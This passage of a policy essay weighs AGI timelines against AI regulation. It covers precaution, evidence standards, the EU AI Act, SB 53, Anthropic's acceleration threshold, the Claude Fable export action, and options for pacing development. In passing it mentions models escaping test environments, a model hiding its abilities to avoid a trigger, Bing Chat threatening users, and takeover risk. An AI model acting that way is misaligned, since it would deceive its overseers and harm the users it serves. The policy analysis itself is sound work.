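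A near date also reduces the value of waiting to learn more. If work on a measure starts a year late, the very near forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before a measure that takes three months to put in place, and an 80% chance of arriving before a law that takes two years. In those cases, the year of study would have produced a better measure too late to use it.

The example leaves out two points in favor of slow measures. First, people may be able to prevent a disaster after AGI arrives. Alexander's median gap between AGI and the point of no return is ten years, and if he is right, even a slow law begun today would probably be in time. F should give the chance that it is too late, which may be quite different from the chance that AGI exists. Second, a law may do more good than a quick measure. On the very near forecast, if both start today, the three-month measure is in time in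 90% of cases and the law in 30%, so the law is still the better choice if it averts more than three times as much harm when it is in time.

Ord applies the same reasoning to slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, so a book on AI risk would keep about 80% of the value it would have if there were no hurry, but less than 20% on the very near forecast. Ord recommends that governments prepare more for an early arrival, but he thinks specialists in AI safety may be neglecting slow work. A reader of *Broad Timelines* disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that most people should focus on short timelines because an early arrival would be riskier and because it is easier to plan for a world that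 has changed less.

### How precaution can backfire

Early rules may lock in mistakes. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53. He worries that each rule shapes later ones, so a premature rule could help cause what it was meant to prevent. For example, nobody yet knows whether future models will learn on the job by keeping long notes or by continually changing their own weights, and the two might need completely different rules.

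This objection is strongest when AGI is far away. If AGI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from companies and methods that regulators already know, so rules written for today's models have a reasonable chance of fitting. By 2035, the methods and the leading companies may both have changed. Ord gives the example of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which may work well if AGI comes soon. But by 2035 China would have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. So people who expect AGI late have good reason to prefer rules that depend little on how models work, such as a duty to report serious incidents.

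Advocates of precaution can also lose credibility when the danger doesn't arrive on time. In December 2024, Miles Brundage's *Time's Up for AI Policy* called for comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025, if not earlier. Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, expected AI to exceed people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. The deadline passed with neither the regulation nor a catastrophe. He could still be right, because his deadline was for preparations and the few years aren't over. But a legislator who remembers it may take the next deadline less seriously. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

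Whether a warning is worth the risk depends on how near the danger is. Suppose the government has a 50% chance of acting on a first warning, but only 30% after a false alarm. If the danger has a 10% chance of coming this year and a 40% chance of coming later, warning now and again later leads to timely action in

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 17%

of cases. Saving the only warning for later does better, at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. If the danger has a 30% chance of coming this year and a 20% chance of coming later, warning both times gives 21% and waiting gives only 10%. People who expect AGI very soon are therefore right to speak up even if a false alarm would hurt them. They can limit the damage by giving a range of dates, and by resting whatever they can on things that have already happened. Nobody needs a forecast to argue for better isolation of AI agents after the break-in at Hugging Face.

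A third complaint is that a small chance of a vast harm can justify anything. The game developer Casey Muratori asked Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, whether he would drive to work if each car journey had a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity. Shapira said he wouldn't. Few people would disagree, but the same reasoning soon becomes hard to limit.

The worked example has this problem. On the far forecast, the three-month measure wasn't worth starting because the disaster cost $1 trillion. If the disaster is instead the death of all eight billion people, a one-point gain in timeliness saves

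0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 8 billion = 1.6 million

lives on average. Even at $1 million a life, the benefit is about a thousand times the cost, and the forecast hardly matters any more. Counting future generations as well would make almost any precaution worthwhile against a one-in-a-billion risk.

But people who oppose a precaution can use the same calculation. A pause might have a tiny chance of causing extinction, perhaps by pushing development into secret military programmes. When the probabilities are tiny on both sides, nobody can tell which is larger, and the calculation is as paralysing as the strong precautionary principle. It gives useful guidance only if there is a plausible account of how the harm would happen and some reason to think the precaution would reduce it.

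Most estimates in this debate are not tiny. The AI policy researcher Stephen Casper, who expects existing power structures to make a sudden AI takeover difficult, told Shapira in 2026 that he put the chance of doom at 5 to 10%. He considers that high enough to make the danger the main concern, as long as people can do something about it. The complaint about tiny probabilities is fair against someone who demands drastic action over a one-in-a-million risk, but rejecting precaution against a 5% risk requires a different argument, such as that the estimate is wrong or that the precaution wouldn't work.

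### How much evidence a rule should need

Some people who worry about premature rules call for "evidence-based" AI policy. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers make major commitments. Governor Gavin Newsom had argued similarly when he vetoed SB 1047, insisting that regulation be based on empirical evidence and science.

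Casper and colleagues reply that the standard is unfair because the evidence is biased. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and a record of past success is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth. Technology companies also pay for or employ much of the research community, and they choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are a more recent example.

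Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that an industry can exploit honest uncertainty. But smoking and climate change are famous because the warnings were right, so they can't show how often warnings are wrong. The comparison is also unfair to many of the people who want more evidence, as Casper and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling them a diverse coalition.

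The paper's most useful idea is to require different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rule. A *substantive* regulation, such as a ban on releasing certain models, limits what developers may do. A *process* regulation, such as a requirement to register large models, assess risks or report incidents, limits how they do it. Lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone a reporting requirement, because reports give governments evidence. If a reporting rule covers too many companies, the harm is mostly extra paperwork.

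Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and documents that courts can compare between companies. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers in case the documents turn up in a lawsuit, so a company that investigates carefully may put itself at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues think comparable documents would reverse this incentive. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

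By mid-2025 Bommasani's group was proposing many of the same measures. It wanted governments to encourage tests before release, require large companies to disclose more, track harm after release and protect outside researchers who investigate models in good faith. It too warned that the tobacco industry had used uncertainty to prevent regulation. It also disclosed several members' ties to AI companies, which Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article for omitting. In August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, called for more transparency and evidence-generating reports from frontier developers, and there is now little disagreement about gathering evidence.

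The remaining disagreement is about what to do until the evidence comes in, and the answer depends heavily on how soon AGI is expected. Suppose a reporting law takes a year to pass, useful evidence takes another year to accumulate, and a law based on that evidence takes two more, for a total of four years. That delay is tolerable on the far forecast, which gives AGI only a 4% chance of arriving within three years. The very near forecast gives it an 80% chance of arriving in that time, at least a year before the second law is ready. Process regulation imposes little burden and is hard to regret, but it prevents little harm unless somebody acts on what it reveals.

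Governments could save time by agreeing in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. Bommasani's group recommends studying such if-then rules, which are common in fiscal and disaster policy. The rules also let people who disagree about the date agree on a policy. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can accept strict limits on models that escape from secure test environments, because on their forecast the limits may not apply for decades. But the rules depend on a trigger people can measure, and a model that hides its abilities might never set it off.

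If AGI is very near, governments may need some substantive rules before the evidence meets Bommasani's standard. The best candidates are rules that take effect quickly, do little damage if they are mistaken and expire unless renewed. A waiting period before companies use new models for AI research fits these criteria better than a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### Reasons to act whatever the date

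Stephen Casper (2025) thinks the AI safety community asks too often when transformative AI will arrive. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he doubts that one critical moment will decide humanity's future. If people survive the arrival of transformative AI, he argues, either a small coalition will control it or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as nuclear weapons and other powerful technologies have, and to reach some people who are reckless or malicious. Making AI do what its operators want won't protect others from these people.

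Casper's main example is nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem, since reactors generate power and bombs explode when their operators want them to. Nuclear war remains a danger because of institutions rather than engineering. Casper therefore wants governments to build expertise, demand transparency and prepare for disasters, and to continue indefinitely.

This argument works well for harms that happen repeatedly. If AI causes serious incidents at a rate of r a year, and an institution would prevent a fraction a of them, then delaying the institution by d years costs about

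r × a × d

extra incidents. With four incidents a year and an institution that prevents half, a one-year delay costs two incidents whether AGI is one year away or thirty. Cyberattacks and escaped test agents are already harms of this kind. *Preparing despite uncertainty* makes a related point, arguing that current and near-future AI will reshape economies and security even if AGI doesn't arrive within three to five years, and that failing to manage those changes would make AGI more dangerous when it comes.

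The argument is weaker against a single irreversible event. A commenter on Casper's essay replied that AI much smarter than people would transform institutions so thoroughly that most of their current problems would disappear, leaving "a few decades at most" in which humans could influence the outcome. Another agreed that institutions are needed but denied that they can replace technical work. Laboratories that study dangerous viruses need both secure equipment and people who insist on using it. The second reply seems right, and it is compatible with Casper's conclusion. Good institutions would be useful on any timeline, but a government with limited staff has to choose what to build first. Under the very near forecast, it would start with a team that can respond to an emergency in March and leave a new ministry for later.

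Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that even sceptics' forecasts are now short enough to justify preparation. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might come within 10 or 20 years. They argued that safety research and international agreements could take just as long, so work should begin at once. People with "long" timelines did not expect human-level AI within 30 years and thought preparation was a waste of time. Many of today's sceptics expect it in 10 to 20 years, as people with short timelines once did. If the old argument for starting at once was sound, these sceptics should now accept it.

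Toner recalls a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. LEAP's comparatively cautious experts now give AGI about twice that chance by 2039, though LEAP's median of 2050 is still well beyond the 10 to 20 years that Toner attributes to the sceptics. Opinion has changed less outside AI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* recalled that somebody had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them. They laughed, and the reply was "not in our lifetimes".

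Her argument is strongest for work that takes a decade or more, such as building a research field, training inspectors or negotiating a treaty. Such work has to start long before anyone is sure it will be necessary, and 20 years is not much time for it. The argument is a weaker reason to hurry an ordinary law. On the far forecast, delaying a two-year law by a year loses only two points, so a sceptic could agree with Toner and still spend another year writing a better law.

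## Can rules be made and enforced in the time forecast?

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, governments will mostly have to rely on rules they already have. If AGI arrives around LEAP's median date of 2050, governments would have time to pass a law, discover its faults and replace it more than once.

### Laws and accords

These are the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

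| Measure | Proposed | Agreed | In force | Binding? | Who or what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 (the Act as a whole) | 2024 | August 2025 | Yes | Possibly models that never reach the European market |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024, new dates July 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Most frontier development |
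| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yes | Any power to stop a model |
| White House accord | No public draft | September 2026 | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 | No | Chinese developers |
| Paris Call | No public draft | November 2026 | No deadlines | No | The US, China, Google and Meta |
| UN framework | November 2026 | Goal of November 2027 | No date | No | Every country, so far |
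| Britain's Manchester Compact | November 2026 | Goal of 2027 | No date | No | Every country, so far |
| US ban on superintelligence | September 2026 | Not passed | No date | Would bind US developers | Developers elsewhere |

The slowest of the binding rules are the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, and the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years later. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus took only eight months from proposal to law. It also banned AI apps that produce fake nude pictures of people, and that ban already applies. So European legislators can move quickly when they want to relax a deadline or when a harm is obvious.

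The postponement matters less for AGI than it might seem, because "high-risk" in the Act mostly means uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Other parts of the Act require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. But these duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

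California's law, SB 53, comes closer to covering that case. Large developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. SB 53 took a year from introduction to coming into force, or nearly two counting from the introduction of SB 1047, which was vetoed. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a fine of that size would hardly influence a decision about its next model.

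The White House accord is the fastest of the new agreements. President Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. The accord is voluntary, so any company can leave it.

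International efforts are further behind. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The AI Futures Project suggests the reverse order, because a government can regulate its own companies without waiting for anyone else to agree.

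In the United States, Sanders and Casar's bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by November 2027. Guterres's deadline falls in the same month, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems begin the month after. Kokotajlo's forecast therefore implies that the only rules likely to matter are those already in force and those that can be introduced within a few months.

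### Promises with a trigger

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave if-then rules their name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in 2024. Under such a rule, if a model gains a specified dangerous capability, then the developer must delay the model until specified safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would first have to make sure customers couldn't easily get it to do so.

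Companies had started making such promises a year earlier. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

The trigger has to come early enough for the developer to build the safeguards. Suppose that AI's effect on the speed of research doubles every D months and that the safeguards take L months to build. To have them ready when the speedup reaches X, a company has to start when it reaches

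X / 2^(L/D)

If safeguards must be ready when the speedup reaches 2, and the speedup doubles every 12 months, then safeguards that take six months have to be started at a speedup of 1.4. If they take a year, work has to start at 1, before there is any speedup to measure. A trigger can therefore serve as a deadline for slow safeguards, such as strong security, but not as a signal to start work on them.

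### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

In 2025 Anthropic said it would strengthen its security before releasing a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company or accelerate progress too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic has since revised the threshold, most recently for its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The threshold is now reached when AI speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. By then, Rodriguez explains, the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

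The August report said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

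Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, compared METR's main report with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold "has already been crossed". Her conclusion is understandable, since METR estimates that the pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, which is very close to what the policy describes.

There are reasonable grounds for disagreeing. The threshold concerns acceleration caused by AI, and Lifland and colleagues credit AI with only a 1.7-fold speedup. Toby Ord also argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually gives a one-off jump in ability, and that adjusting for this lowers the measured acceleration to about 1.4-fold. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that test scores were the main evidence Anthropic hadn't redacted, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

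This dispute exposes a gap in how companies write triggers. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was 2 or more. A rule that applies when the best estimate reaches 2 would not have taken effect yet, but one that applies when there is a 10% chance of having reached 2 already would have. The second rule makes more sense as an early warning.

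Anthropic's position changed during November. In its amended share prospectus of 2 November, it said it might soon reach the threshold but had not determined that any current model exceeded it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. According to Rodriguez, writing after METR's report came out, Anthropic said in its latest filing that it had now crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected from its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy and on new security measures. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next big training run and the 14-day wait before new models do AI research followed at the end of the month. It is hard to know how much the threshold influenced these steps, because Amodei had been calling for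 a slowdown since September.

The threshold was useful because it gave METR and everyone else a published number to hold Anthropic to. But it was a weak constraint, because Anthropic writes the policy, does most of the measuring and can change the rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the current version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise by the time it came due. In 2023 it said that before it reached its third level of risk, it would define the fourth, including the tests that would give warning of it. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but had not published those tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had replaced it. Anthropic also pointed out that its policy contained capability thresholds for the fourth level.

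Commercial pressure on the policy will probably grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its core plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that rivals will beat it if it fails. Anthropic would have to treat achieving this as both a business success and a safety warning. An independent trust appoints four of the company's seven directors, but the seven founders could dissolve the trust if most voting shareholders agreed. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over, say, whether to delay a model for extra tests.

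### The June action against Claude Fable

A president can act much faster than a legislature. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, Anthropic's newest model. Officials said they had information that a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, was dangerous. Anthropic said the jailbreak was nothing special. The administration also gave other reasons, including that Amodei had been unresponsive, which Anthropic denied, according to Shapira in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*.

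The ban didn't last. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5 later described Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model, and the company put Fable 5.2 on general release in November.

Liron Shapira called the action "a clown show" but was happy about it, because nobody could now say that the US government was incapable of stopping a frontier model. He is right about that, but the precedent is less helpful for anyone who wants a considered policy. Prakash Narayanan, his debate opponent, thought such unstructured regulation looked selective and almost vengeful, and would lead technology companies to mistrust the government. A company that expects arbitrary treatment has less reason to tell officials about a dangerous result.

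Taking a model away from customers also does little to stop its developer from using it to build a better one. To prevent that, an order would have to cover internal use, and inspectors would have to check that the company obeyed. The government had no such inspectors in June. The vetting order that Trump signed that month applies only if the developer agrees, so companies faced both a voluntary test and an unpredictable ban.

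### What evaluators inside a company can do

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside inspectors can achieve, and how quickly. In May METR reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. By November METR had produced its own estimate of the speedup. No law required any of this, and Anthropic was able to arrange it in months.

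The terms of access vary a great deal. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. For the report on acceleration, METR saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Companies may let evaluators see more if they can control what gets published, but then the public can learn less. A government could improve on this by requiring companies to show the unredacted version to officials with security clearance.

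Evaluators also can't order a company to stop. They can report that a model may have crossed a threshold, as METR did, but the company decides what to do. To enforce a speed limit, somebody with legal authority would have to act on the evaluators' findings.

### Ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could today, with almost no preparation, require companies to control the pace of frontier development, though preparing would make this cheaper and more effective. Its simplest option is a temporary halt in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep earning money, and inspectors could easily check that they complied.

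A gentler version would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models. Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, the project would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that secretly used the safety share to work on capabilities would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. The project assumes that some safety research would still improve capabilities, by as much as devoting another 5% of computing power to them would.

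Suppose a company now spends half its computing power on improving its models. Cutting that to an effective 10% is a fivefold reduction. Under Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research, and if researchers got as much done as before, progress would slow to

0.2^0.45 ≈ 48%

of its former pace. The real slowdown would be greater, because AI researchers need computing power too.

The government could instead bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training. This is much stricter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed, but how much it would slow research depends on who is right about recursive self-improvement. If today's best model speeds up research by 10% and the nine-month-old one by 7%, the rule slows research by less than 3%. If today's model triples the pace and the older one raises it by 50%, the rule cuts the pace in half. A sceptic of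 recursive self-improvement could therefore accept the rule, expecting it to slow research only slightly.

The project's ideal is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap it at perhaps 1% a month. This would reward companies for making models safer as well as for slowing down. But 1% a month is an enormous risk. If three companies each ran it independently for 18 months, the total would be

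1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

which is close to the 40% that the project gives as an example of what the United States might achieve while staying ahead of China. If slowing down stretched the dangerous period to three years, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of 66%. The cap would have to fall as development slowed, and nobody can yet estimate such risks to within a percentage point.

The project also worries that a government could punish a company it disliked by pressing assessors to call it risky. A limit on computing power is less open to this abuse because it applies equally to every company. After the Fable episode, this risk is a strong reason to start with the simpler rules.

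Competition from China limits how much time the US could gain by slowing AI development on its own. The project estimates that the US leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it learns a lot from American models. Slowing down alone could therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement might gain decades.

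Members of the project disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now. They agree that it should begin at roughly the Automated Coder stage, and that the government should run trials immediately. One risk of waiting is that companies may have gone well past an Automated Coder by the time everyone accepts that one exists.

### Preparation and resilience

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, is more doubtful about the danger. It finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but says it is much less clear how far this will accelerate AI or how risky it would be. It therefore proposes 23 measures that should be worth having even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. They include mandatory incident reporting, better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and at least $84 million a year for the government's Center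 for AI Standards and Innovation, about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised from its share listing.

IFP also proposes a version of pacing in Karnofsky's if-then form. The government would specify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to serving customers, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. The proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's rules on computing power, but IFP would act later and expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

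IFP argues that preparation also protects against bad policy. If a serious accident happens and the government has no plan, frightened politicians may adopt a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres. This gives people who doubt the danger a reason to prepare for it, because they would be subject to those rules too.

Resilience has a clear advantage over pacing because better-protected hospitals and power grids are safer from every attacker, including those using foreign or freely available models that no American rule can slow. But the upgrades take years and offer little protection against an AI that has taken control of the company that built it. Pacing can allow more time for these upgrades, and resilience reduces the harm if pacing fails, so a government has little reason to choose only one.

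### Measures for near and far dates

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is right, and others depend on the date.

| Measure | If AGI comes within about two years | If AGI comes after 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | Useful if they start within months | Useful |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Useful where the law already exists | Useful, and the record grows |
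| Isolating agents and preventing theft | Useful, though the strongest security may come late | Useful |
| Defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases | Partly ready | Useful against many other threats |
| Research only with older models | Slows development substantially | Costs little until AI speeds up research a lot |
| An immediate halt to frontier training | Could buy up to about a year | Expensive, with little benefit |
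| Technology for verifying treaties | Probably late | Necessary for lasting international limits |
| New power stations to keep the American lead | Late | May help |

The first four are good choices for a government that doesn't know what to believe, because they address things that have already happened, such as the attack on Hugging Face and the understatement in Anthropic's August report. The rule about older models is also a good choice if regulators can enforce it cheaply, because its cost rises only as the danger it addresses grows.

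Verification is the clearest example of a measure that helps mainly if AGI arrives later. IFP wants the government and industry to develop ways of checking what a data centre is doing, and to build one that outsiders can fully verify. An agreement with China would need something like this, since neither country will trust the other's word. Even a fast programme to develop this would probably take years. People who expect AGI in 2027 could still support it, because their forecast may be wrong and because a pause would give engineers longer to finish.

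Halting training makes sense only if the danger is close, but the legal power to order a halt is worth having before then. Congress could create that power now, apply it to every developer above a certain size, specify the evidence needed to use it, and let it expire unless renewed. A president facing a real emergency would then have a better tool than the export controls that briefly removed Claude Fable.
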